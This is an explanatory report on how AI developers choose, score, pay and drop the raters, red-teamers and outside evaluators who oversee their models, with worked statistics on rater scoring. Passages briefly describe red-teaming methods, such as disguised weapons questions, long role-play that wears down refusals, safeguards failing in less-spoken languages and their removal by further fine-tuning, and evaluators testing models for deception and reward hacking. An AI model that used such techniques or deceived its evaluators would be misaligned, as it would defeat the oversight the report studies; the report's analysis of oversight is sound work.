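# Who chooses the people who rate, attack and evaluate AI models, and can fixed rules limit that power?

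## Who oversees an AI model, and who decides who they are?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, depend on people to judge how those systems behave. A model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which alone does not teach it to prefer a helpful answer to a harmful one. Developers therefore pay people to compare the model's answers, and train it further on their choices. They also ask people to attack the model before release, and allow a few outside organisations to examine the model or the company. In this report, an *overseer* is any person or organisation whose judgement helps to train, test or check an AI model.

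AI models have three kinds of overseers. Raters compare, score or correct model outputs for pay. Red-teamers try to make a model behave badly so that the developer can find and fix its faults. Outside evaluators are organisations separate from the developer, and they test a model or assess the developer's safety practices. Developers usually choose their own overseers, either directly or through a firm they hire, and often base the choice on how people performed in earlier work.

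### How a rater's choice becomes a model's behaviour

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026) divides into four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

1. Raters see several answers to the same prompt and rank them. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers at a time, according to Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of what developers have published about their methods. Nine ranked answers yield up to 36 pairs of a better and a worse one.
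2. Where several raters have judged the same answers, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority vote.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives every answer a number.
4. The original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the original model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

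Developers ask for comparisons because people are inconsistent when they hand out absolute marks; the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives this as the reason for showing raters two outputs at a time. A simple formula then links the comparisons to the scores. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

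Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. An option that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The reward model predicts how the raters would judge the answers they never see, which is nearly all of them. So a habit that a few dozen people share can end up in a product with hundreds of millions of users. If the raters tend to pick the more confident of two answers, the reward model will learn to score confidence highly, and the finished model will sound confident to every user.

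Direct Preference Optimization, a popular variant, trains the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but it needs the same human choices. In a larger change, developers now often have an AI system do the ranking, following principles that people have written. Chalkidis describes a growing reliance on this kind of AI feedback. It reduces the number of human comparisons, but people still choose the principles. In its 2025 published account of Claude 4, Anthropic also still mentions workers who select preferred outputs.

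### What red-teamers and outside evaluators add

A rater mostly judges what a model does in normal use, while a red-teamer looks for unusual requests that make it fail, such as a disguised question about weapons or a long role-play that gradually overcomes a refusal. The same person can do both jobs. In Anthropic's early work, as Chalkidis recounts, crowdworkers tried to get harmful replies from the model and then marked the more harmful of two, so the company found a fault and got a comparison for training at the same time.

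Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, compare red-teaming before release to penetration testing, the practice of hiring people to break into one's own computer network. They point out that a creative attacker can chain several small weaknesses into a serious one, which a fixed checklist misses. They also note that the results depend on the attackers' skill. A red team's findings show that a model is at least that bad, but not how much worse it could be.

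Outside evaluators have a wider scope, at least in principle. Most of their tests concern a model's capabilities, such as whether it could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and, increasingly, its tendencies, such as whether it deceives its users. They examine a developer's safeguards less often, and at the start of 2026 Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a leading company's safety culture.

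Some evaluators review a company's own assessments of its models. When Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, the non-profit evaluator METR reviewed it using internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. More recently, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a plan for Transluce staff to work inside OpenAI's offices for six weeks and assess how well the company's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task).

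AI evaluation is a small field, with a few hundred full-time staff across the specialised non-profits and government institutes, according to Brundage and colleagues. A developer that wants a friendlier evaluator has few to choose from, and there are few other clients for an evaluator that loses a developer's favour.

### Six powers

An organisation can take part in oversight without having a say in how it is run. In 2025 Kenya's AI Safety Institute joined an international exercise to test AI agents. Its researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test material into Kiswahili, and are named as authors in the final report. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and no document shows Kenya running a model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to distinguish control over what a test measures from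 control over the computing power, money and model access needed to run it. Whoever supplies those resources also sets the terms, including who is eligible, for how long, whether the arrangement continues, and what the evaluator may publish.

The same terms turn up, in humbler forms, in the working life of a rater. Put together, they make six selection powers:

- to admit, which means deciding who may do the work at all;
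- to score, which means deciding how well they did it;
- to assign, which means deciding who gets which task, model or question;
- to pay or renew, which covers both the fee and the next contract;
- to remove;
- to control access and publication, which means deciding what overseers may see and what they may tell others.

The table shows who usually holds each power. Evidence for the columns on raters and red-teamers is limited because developers publish little about how they select and train these workers, as Chalkidis found. OpenAI has given no such details for GPT-4 or its successors.

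| Power | Raters | Red-teamers | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit | A data-work firm, to the developer's specification, or the developer | The developer, or a data-work firm | The developer, by invitation or negotiation |
| Score | The developer or the firm, often against answers the developer wrote | The developer, which decides what counts as a successful attack | Nobody formally; the developer forms its own view |
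| Assign | The firm or the developer | The developer | The developer and the evaluator, by contract |
| Pay or renew | The firm, with the developer's money | The developer or the firm | Developers and charitable funders pay; the developer renews access |
| Remove | The firm or the developer | The developer or the firm | The developer, by not granting access again |
| Control access and publication | The developer | The developer | The developer, within limits the evaluator has negotiated |

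The right-hand column has exceptions. Anyone can test a public product without an invitation, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute choose and pay their own staff. But these bodies have mostly needed the developer's consent to see a model before its release.

These powers are separate, which matters because a company can give up one and keep another. It could let a neutral fund pay evaluators and still decide alone who sees the next model. Brundage and colleagues want payment to be independent of the results, but they worry that an evaluator may still hold back if it believes that future work or continued access depends on pleasing the company.

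### Why a good record is not a neutral test

Four terms are useful from here on. A *track record* is the scored history of a person's or organisation's past judgements, which a chooser consults when deciding on future work. For example, a rater who has given the expected answer to 940 of 1,000 test items has a track record of 94%. *Discretion* is freedom to choose case by case without having to follow a published rule, as when a manager fills a red team with people who were easy to work with last time. *Rule-bound selection* means choosing by criteria and procedures that the chooser has published in advance and cannot change for a particular case. For example, a company might announce a pass mark in January and have to accept everyone who reaches it in June. *Capture* is an overseer's drift towards serving the party it oversees, with or without dishonesty. An evaluator is captured if its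 drafts grow milder with every contract until the company has no corrections left to make, even if every sentence in its reports is true.

Choosing people by track record can still allow favouritism, because somebody has to decide which performance counts and somebody has to measure it. A red-teamer's record could mean the number of successful attacks, the harm the worst one might do, or the number of new attacks, and each measure could put a different person at the top. Raters are usually scored with *gold questions*, test items with predetermined answers that the developer mixes into ordinary work. Coyne argues that when the developer's own staff supplied the answers, the score measures conformity to the developer.

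Sometimes raters are chosen because they agree with a model's designers. Coyne distinguishes three reasons for wanting a rater's judgement: to extend the designers' own preferences to cases they have no time for, to supply knowledge the designers lack, or to speak for the public. OpenAI's researchers openly chose the first for InstructGPT. They said they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they screened contractors partly for agreement with themselves. A rater who agrees with the researchers is competent at that job. Selecting for agreement becomes a problem when a company wants an independent opinion, or tells the public that it has one.

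A company may choose overseers who lack the skill to find a model's faults. Or it may choose agreeable overseers, who see the faults but keep quiet about them, soften them, or share the company's view that they are not faults. Outsiders will find it hard to tell these problems apart. If a red team reports nothing serious, it may have been unskilled or obliging, or the model may have been safe.

The remedies conflict. Suppose a company gives its raters twenty gold questions, of which fifteen have factual answers and five are matters of taste, such as whether a blunt reply to a grieving user is better than a soothing one. A careful rater gets every fact right but disagrees with the company on all five matters of taste, and scores 75%. A careless rater gets four facts wrong but shares the company's taste, and scores 80%. If the company sets a pass mark of 80% to screen out careless work, it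 loses the careful rater and keeps the careless one.

Dropping the test can let in raters who do poor work. Anthropic did roughly this in 2022, when it did not filter raters by agreement and hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for the lack of checking. It still had to ban a few people whose data were very poor. The imaginary company would do better to score raters only on questions of fact and not on questions of taste. But that works only where people agree on which questions are which, and whether an answer is harmful is often partly a question of fact and partly one of taste.

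With outside evaluators, the conflict tends to run the other way, because rules against choosing agreeable people can also exclude competent ones. The people who know most about advanced models have often worked for the companies that make them, and many own shares in those companies. Brundage and colleagues fear that banning all of them would leave too few qualified auditors. As a compromise, they would bar only lead auditors from holding shares in the company under review and have everyone else on the team disclose theirs.

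AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) therefore list expertise and independence as separate requirements. Neither document can settle who meets them. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some critics distrust certain evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in the dangers of AI. These critics are also concerned about agreeableness, but towards a movement rather than a company.

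## How do labs pick, score and drop raters and red-teamers?

A new rater usually applies, takes a qualifying test and perhaps does trial work before starting ordinary tasks. Reviewers then score those tasks, and the scores help decide whether the rater gets better work, the same work or none. InstructGPT, a small project from 2022, is still one of the best-documented cases because OpenAI published the test it gave its contractors.

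### The InstructGPT test

OpenAI found its 40 or so contractors through the freelance site Upwork and through Scale AI, a data-work firm. Raters on earlier projects had mostly judged summaries, but these would see requests of every kind, some of them on sensitive subjects. The researchers therefore wanted people who would notice toxic, sexual, violent or political material. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), they judged candidates in four ways:

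1. Candidates flagged sensitive passages in a set of prompts and answers. The researchers had already flagged the same set, and they measured how often the two agreed.
2. Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers measured agreement with their own rankings.
3. Candidates wrote replies to a few delicate prompts. The researchers marked each reply from 1 to 7.
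4. Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, and it hoped this question would help it assemble a team with a broad range.

The pass marks were 75% agreement on the first two tasks and 6 out of 7 for the writing, but the researchers called these cut-offs "soft". They looked at anonymised results and made the final choice "subjectively". Even this unusually open procedure left them a good deal of discretion, since they could accept a candidate who agreed with them 73% of the time and reject one who agreed 77% of the time.

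The 75% mark was also demanding. The raters OpenAI hired agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the researchers on an earlier summarisation project agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The two-point gap between these figures and 75% means little, because the tasks differed and the margins of error are wide. But candidates apparently had to agree with the researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other, so a capable person could fall short through ordinary disagreement.

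OpenAI hired a second group of raters from the same two sources without testing them. These raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more often than the tested group did, and they also strongly preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor, GPT-3. The test may still have worked, because it measured alertness to sensitive material and agreement with the researchers, and people who do well on both can still differ from one another.

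After raters passed the test, the researchers continued to define what counted as a good judgement, rewriting the instructions as the project went on and answering raters' questions in a shared chat room. During training they told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, and for the final evaluations they reversed the order. A rater who preferred a cautious, accurate answer to a more useful one would have been breaking the instructions during training but following them in the final evaluations.

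Data-work firms also have difficulty scoring ordinary work for a client. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, the researchers sent Scale AI written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had judged themselves. Many of the comparisons had no clearly right answer, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that low agreement complicated Scale's quality control. The researchers also thought it "perilous" to let the people whose ratings had trained a model evaluate it, because the model might have learned to exploit quirks in how they rated.

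### Hiring through intermediaries

Developers now get much of this work through brokers that find, check and pay raters. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as brokers, and OpenAI and Meta among their clients. Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 as a recruitment platform, and the company says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week.

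The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their New Job Is to Teach AI to Replace Them"), describes the experience of one of them, a writer under the pseudonym Katya. An advertisement from a recruiter, Crossing Hurdles, offered copywriting from $45 an hour and led her to Mercor's site. There an AI interviewer called Melvin, a male voice with no face, asked her detailed questions about her CV. Some weeks later Mercor emailed her an offer. She had to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

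Katya joined several hundred people writing questions that a user might ask a chatbot. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and a long list of criteria for judging other answers. Each task took hours and then went to reviewers. AI companies pay for these lists because most professional work has no automatic test. A computer can check whether a program runs, but not whether an advertisement is good. Katya never learned whose model she was training because her managers spoke only of "the client".

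Two days after she started, the project paused, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. Mercor's next offer arrived on a Sunday, with a video briefing 45 minutes after she signed. That left no time for trial work, so Mercor must have relied on what it already knew about her or expected to catch poor work later.

Pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising that rate for attorneys, and Bianet reports rates of $150 an hour or more for other specialists. At the lower end, Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union's Alphabet branch and the advocacy group TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds of respondents also spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, a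 quarter spent more than eight, and only 30% said they were paid for the wait. Eight unpaid hours would reduce the real wage of a worker with median pay and hours to less than $12 an hour. The union has a stake in the matter and the sample is small, but the waiting time shows how much the power to assign work matters even when nobody is formally dismissed.

Credentials seem to lead to better-paid work more often than a good record does. In 2023, Google began building a team of "super raters" by recruiting people with advanced degrees in particular fields. The union found that many ordinary data workers saw no prospect of advancement. Contractors on OpenAI's projects can move up to reviewing others' work, but the criteria for that job are not public.

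### How reviewers check the work

Leaked instruction guides describe what OpenAI's contract raters do. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes a project in which hundreds of contractors read real users' conversations with ChatGPT. They pick a task from a dashboard, read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and rate and criticise a set of answers. They watch for flattery and for answers in which ChatGPT presents itself as too human. A guide also specifies a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", which is partly a matter of taste.

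The rule reviewers enforce most visibly is a ban on using AI to do the rating. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which can involve more than ten thousand people. One of them called AI use "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Reviewers may not use AI detectors, which their guidelines describe as unreliable. Instead, they look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation such as too many dashes, and suspiciously quick work, and judge these signs together.

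The guidelines also tell reviewers not to explain their suspicions to the rater, because a rater who knows the signs can hide them. This is a reasonable way to catch cheats, but it gives an honest rater little to respond to. Someone who writes fast and likes dashes may receive a letter about the "authenticity" of their work, as one of Cox's sources did, without learning which passages raised suspicion. That contractor admitted using AI, but it is harder to say how many of the others had. Contractors often post examples in their chat channels and ask whether AI wrote them. One told Cox that the answer is usually yes, but that is only the opinion of other contractors.

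In the union's survey, more than half of the workers who had a target time for each task felt it was often too short for accurate work. A rater under both sets of rules could lose work for being slow and come under suspicion for being quick.

Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, says it hires people for their expertise and judgement, prohibits the use of language models in its contracts, and removes a person immediately once it has confirmed a violation. The firms do have reason to guard against bad work. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox of choosing answers at random or deliberately choosing the worst one. A rater who pastes in a chatbot's opinion also defeats the purpose of paying for a human one. But because the evidence is secret, nobody outside the firm can check how often reviewers are wrong.

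Confidentiality covers more than suspected cheating. Contractors on these projects are not allowed to speak to the press, and Cox's sources did so anonymously. Some secrecy is reasonable, because the conversations contractors read can contain users' personal details. But a rater could describe an unfair scoring rule without revealing anything about a user.

### When the work stops

Many raters lose their work for reasons unrelated to their scores. In November 2025 Mercor told thousands of contractors that a large project for Meta was over. According to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, people who had lost that project then received offers of similar work for less money. When a whole project closes, a good record doesn't protect a rater. The firm can also exclude raters from the next project by not inviting them, so it doesn't have to remove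 them later.

Developers that employ their raters directly can dismiss them just as abruptly. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had about 1,500 people on the team that trained its chatbot, Grok. It asked them to complete a series of tests on Thursday 11 September 2025 and dismissed at least 500 of them on Friday night, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. The company said by email that it was reducing its team of generalist tutors, its name for raters without a particular specialism. Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* says that xAI would pay the dismissed workers until their contracts ended on 30 November.

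When asked for comment, xAI pointed to a post about hiring in various fields. Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025) describes a plan to increase the number of specialist tutors tenfold. This plan explains why generalists were at risk, but not how xAI chose which of them to keep or what part Thursday's tests played. If the tests decided who stayed, one day's performance may have counted for more than months of ordinary work.

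The following Monday, the team's new leader, Diego Pasini, told the remaining workers that they could "breathe a sigh of relief". The company then cut more jobs and promised a 10% raise to those who stayed, according to Business Insider's *Inside xAI's tumultuous month*. In June 2026, xAI also paused hiring for the specialist team (Miller, 2026, *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*).

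It is harder to tell who is responsible for Google's raters, because Google gets them from suppliers. One supplier, Hitachi's GlobalLogic, divides them into generalist raters and super raters. In 2025 more than 200 contractors, most of them at GlobalLogic, lost their work without warning after rating, rewriting and testing answers from Google's AI products. Goreja, summarising a WIRED investigation for the newspaper Business Standard, adds that some feared they had trained the systems that would replace them.

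Google told The Guardian that suppliers employ the raters and assign them temporarily, in a statement that *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes. Google also said the ratings help to measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". GlobalLogic declined to comment.

The statement was about raters in general and does not explain the dismissals. According to Google, GlobalLogic employed the raters and so had the power to dismiss them. But a supplier keeps only as many raters as its client will pay for, so Google has considerable influence over the number of jobs even if it never chooses who is dismissed. If Google uses ratings to judge whether its products work, the raters are overseers whether or not their scores are used in training.

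### Three ways into a red team

Developers recruit red-teamers in more varied ways. They can invite a group of experts, pay bounties for particular faults, or hold a competition open to anyone.

OpenAI has invited outsiders to red-team its systems since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), the company's staff usually set the first priorities because they have seen the early test results. They then look for people who fit those priorities, considering profession, education, age, gender, location and languages. For GPT-4, the priorities included natural science, cybersecurity and whether the model might seek power. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI needed people with experience of misleading images and of bias.

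The company also decides which version of the model the group will see. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but behaves differently from the eventual product. The finished product has all its safeguards, but is already available to the public. Some red-teamers may explore as they like, and others get a fixed list of threats. They usually record their findings in a set format, often with a risk level for each. OpenAI then decides whether a finding breaks an existing policy, whether it needs a new one, and whether the model's behaviour should change.

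Inviting testers works well when a fault takes expertise or patience to find. Outside testers discovered, for example, that GPT-4o's speech system sometimes started imitating the user's voice. Invitation is worse at reaching people who have no contacts at the company, or whose knowledge nobody there thought to look for. Ahmad and colleagues admit that red-teamers and developers may disagree about what is acceptable, and they want someone outside the company to set the thresholds. Without such thresholds, the company can decide that a real problem reported by a red-teamer does not count.

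A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting faults. The company lists the kinds of fault it will pay for, then decides whether each report qualifies and how much it is worth. It may restrict the programme to people it has invited or vetted. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all had bounties by early 2024, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). But the legal protection that came with them mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into somebody's account, and left out most ways of making a model misbehave.

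Suppose a company offers $10,000 for a single prompt that defeats its safeguards on every question in a list about weapons. A researcher who finds one in an afternoon gets the money, while another who spends a month showing that the model gives worse medical advice in Swahili than in English gets nothing. The bounty attracts skilled people to a fault the company already feared, as the company intended, but it does little to find other kinds of faults. It also favours people who can afford weeks of work that may earn them nothing. Vetting narrows the field further, since a talented amateur may lack credentials.

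Open competitions remove that barrier. Ahmad and colleagues briefly mention two examples, a contest Twitter ran in 2021 to find bias in its algorithms and a public challenge on generative AI in 2023. If the organiser publishes a leaderboard, anyone can see who did best and by what measure. If the organiser then invites the leaders to paid or private work, an unknown person can earn a place that would otherwise have gone to somebody's acquaintance.

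If a leaderboard gives one point for each successful attack, an entrant who succeeds 200 times with a single trick will beat one who finds three unrelated flaws, although the developer would probably learn more from the second. A lab that chose future red-teamers from the top of that leaderboard would get persistent people who are good at repeating an attack. It would miss specialists whose discoveries the scoring rules don't cover and people with little free time. An open contest is also a poor place to test an unreleased model with no safeguards, so invited groups are likely to keep doing the most sensitive work.

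### Vetting and its reasons

Ahmad and colleagues defend close control on security grounds. A red-teamer may find a way to get dangerous material out of a model, and criminals can use the technique if it spreads before the company fixes the fault. The company therefore wants strict rules about who gets access and when they may disclose what they find. OpenAI may also prefer its own employees for tests that would expose trade secrets or create legal problems. Early access may give red-teamers with their own research or businesses an unfair head start, a problem the paper calls "picking early winners".

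Vetting works well against leaks, but it makes the head start from early access a bigger problem because fewer people share it. A small group that gets every new model months before anyone else would lose something valuable if the company stopped inviting it.

These arguments are strongest before release. Once a product is public, a criminal can open an account as easily as a researcher can. The company can still suspend accounts that break its rules, but this may deter researchers more than criminals, because researchers want to publish under their real names and keep using the product.

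### The case for protecting uninvited researchers

Longpre and colleagues, many of whom do this kind of research themselves, found that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited testing for most kinds of sensitive fault. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing work in the public interest. One artist showed that Midjourney's image generator would reproduce copyrighted pictures. The company repeatedly suspended the artist's accounts without warning or explanation, and the artist lost the subscription fee each time.

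Several companies offered special access programmes for researchers. Some applicants never heard back, and others were rejected without explanation. Longpre and colleagues describe a "strong impression" that knowing an OpenAI employee improved one's chances. They also report that researchers chose safer topics or delayed publication for fear of losing access. They gathered these accounts in informal conversations with colleagues and concede that the sample is skewed, especially because it leaves out anyone the rules had deterred altogether. The accounts show that favouritism was possible and that researchers suspected it, but not how common it was.

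The benefits of uninvited testing are easier to show. Outside researchers testing released models have found that safeguards can fail in less widely spoken languages and a customer can sometimes remove them by training the model further through the company's own service.

Longpre and colleagues propose two commitments. One is a *legal safe harbour*, a company's promise not to sue people who test its products in good faith. In the United States, the main legal threats to them are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and a section of copyright law that bans getting around technical locks. Researchers would have to respect users' privacy, test only the agreed systems, report faults promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The promise would cover only civil lawsuits, because a company cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, for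 example over illegal images that a researcher had caused a model to produce.

A *technical safe harbour* would protect researchers' accounts. In one version, universities or other trusted bodies would approve researchers, give them traceable access and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta has let the University of Michigan act as a go-between in this way for research on its social media data. A company could pick only friendly partners, so Longpre and colleagues propose that a US government research programme help choose them. In the other version, the company would keep control of access but publish its criteria and let researchers appeal suspensions, ideally to an independent reviewer.

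Both versions select people by fixed rules, but the legal version, unusually, has no list of approved people and protects anyone who follows the rules. This works only if someone other than the company decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves, at their "sole discretion". OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal, but the wording remained ambiguous.

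The main difficulty for a company is that researchers and criminals can send identical prompts. Longpre and colleagues would tell them apart afterwards by checking whether the person had followed the disclosure rules. That seems good enough for insults or copied pictures, because a delay of some days does little harm. It is less convincing for instructions on making a biological weapon, which are dangerous as soon as the model gives them, whatever the person's motive. A sensible policy might require vetting for a short, published list of such subjects and protect everyone who tests other subjects.

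The table shows who would hold each of the six selection powers under each route. The entries for bounties and competitions describe the usual design, and individual programmes may differ.

| Route | Admit | Score | Assign | Pay or renew | Remove | Control access and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters from a data-work firm | Firm, to the client's needs | Firm's reviewers, under the client's guidelines | Firm or client; raters may pick from what is on offer | Firm, with the client's money | Firm; client by ending the project | Client and firm |
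| Raters on a developer's staff | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Invited red team | Developer | Developer | Developer, sometimes with freedom to explore | Developer | Developer, by not inviting again | Developer |
| Vetted bounty | Developer | Developer, under published terms | Developer sets the targets | Developer, for each accepted fault | Developer | Developer |
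| Open competition | Anyone may enter | Organiser, by a public measure | Organiser sets the targets | Organiser or sponsor | Organiser | Organiser and developer |
| Uninvited research, no safe harbour | Anyone with an account | No formal score | Researcher | Researcher finds the money | Developer, by suspending the account | Researcher publishes at some legal risk |
| Uninvited research, both safe harbours | Anyone who follows the rules, or an outside body | No formal score | Researcher | Researcher finds the money | Developer, subject to appeal | Researcher, after the agreed delay |

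## How much does a track record reveal?

A data-work firm with thousands of raters cannot know them all personally, so it scores their past work. It can count correct answers to gold questions, whose answers it already knows, measure how often raters agree with one another, or use a statistical model that estimates the raters' error rates and the correct answers together. These methods rest on different assumptions, but all need a lot of data to distinguish a good rater from a slightly better one.

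### Counting correct answers

The simplest score is the share of gold questions that a rater answers correctly. It is a fair estimate of the rater's accuracy on ordinary work if the answer key is right, the gold questions are about as hard as the ordinary ones, and the rater treats both alike. Even then, luck has a large effect on the score.

Take two raters, Ana and Ben, who in the long run get 85% and 80% of questions right. Each answers 50 gold questions, drawn separately. Ana will lead by five points on average, but the gap between their scores varies from test to test, with a standard deviation of

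$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15 + 0.80 \times 0.20}{50}} \approx 0.076$$

or 7.6 percentage points. Ben comes out ahead if the gap falls more than five points below its average, which is 0.66 standard deviations. On a normal, bell-shaped curve, this happens about 25% of the time. More questions reduce the risk, but slowly.

| Gold questions each | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance that Ben outscores Ana |
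|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.6 points | 25% |
| 100 | 5.4 points | 18% |
| 200 | 3.8 points | 9% |
| 400 | 2.7 points | 3% |

Finding bad raters takes far fewer questions. Someone who picks at random between two answers will get about half the questions right, and has almost no chance of beating Ana over 50 questions. A short test is good enough to screen out careless raters, but not to rank those who pass.

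Gold questions also take up time, because someone has to settle the answers and raters produce no new data while answering them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) mentions a rule of thumb for projects that judge raters on gold questions alone: the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of answers the rater gives. By that rule, a rater would answer 50 gold questions in 2,500 tasks and need 160,000 tasks to reach 400.

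Careless raters are also harder to detect when the task is to compare chatbot answers, because reasonable people often prefer different ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model a rater who pays attention on some tasks and picks at random on the rest. If nearly all attentive people prefer the same answer, the random picks soon stand out. If attentive people split evenly, careful and careless raters produce the same pattern of answers, so the question is useless as a test. Gold questions, the ones used to check raters, therefore need near-certain answers and must look like ordinary tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest using between a few tens and a hundred.

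To find such questions with little effort, they ran a reward model over existing comparisons and kept those where its predictions were most confident. In most of the six datasets they tried, the model matched the human choice on more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident. They then tested the method on 90 raters from Prolific, a site that recruits people for research, and compared it with obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to pick the first option. Raters who got all the realistic gold questions right did better on the rest of the work than raters who missed at least one. The obvious checks were less effective at separating better raters from worse ones.

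The drawback of this method is that a reward model is most certain about easy cases. A high score shows that a rater pays attention and agrees with earlier raters on cases where nearly everyone agrees. It reveals much less about how the rater handles subtle cases, where a firm most needs good judgement.

Raters also adjust their effort to the test. Liu and colleagues analyse a contract that pays a basic wage plus a bonus for passing, and measure how far the company's result falls short of what it would get if it could control the rater's effort directly. This shortfall shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, where *n* is the number of questions, whereas the chance of error in an ordinary statistical test falls exponentially with *n*. Going from 50 gold questions to 400 would cut the shortfall by a factor of about 3.5, if the formula holds for such small numbers.

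### Agreement without an answer key

Where there is no answer key, a firm can compare raters with one another. Raw agreement is a poor guide, because two people who rarely use a label will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement, and $p_e$ is the rate expected if both raters assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

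For example, two raters might check 100 answers and each mark ten as harmful, with only five in common. They agree on those five and on 85 harmless ones, so their raw agreement is 90%. They would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is only 0.44. If each had marked half the answers as harmful and they still agreed on 90, kappa would be 0.80. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's tested raters amounts to a kappa of about 0.45 if chance agreement was 50%.

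Kappa depends on how common each label is, so a firm can't fairly compare raters who worked on different mixes of material. It also measures consistency, not accuracy. Two raters who share a mistaken belief about a drug will agree on answers that mention the drug, and a pharmacist who knows the belief is wrong will have the lowest kappa on the team.

### Estimating the raters and the answers together

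In 1979 A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed a model for working out patients' true responses from recorded answers that disagreed, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). The model has since become a standard tool for combining raters' work.

The model gives each rater an error table, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) sets out formally. For every true label, the table holds the chance that the rater will give each possible answer. One rater might call 30% of harmful answers harmless but almost never make the opposite mistake. At the start, the firm knows neither the error tables nor the true labels, so it estimates them in turn. *DAiSEE* (2016), a project that labelled video clips for boredom, confusion and similar states, used these steps:

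1. Estimate the most likely correct label for each item from the raters' answers. A majority vote will do.
2. Treat those labels as correct and calculate each rater's error rates.
3. Estimate the labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a stopping rule applies, such as a fixed number of rounds.

Step 3 can overturn a majority. Suppose harmful and harmless answers are equally common, and one rater is right 90% of the time while two others are right 60% of the time. The accurate rater calls an answer harmful and the other two call it harmless. If the answer is harmful, the chance of these ratings is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is harmless, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The first figure is four times the second, so the answer has an 80% probability of being harmful. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the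 model over majority voting when raters make different kinds of mistakes.

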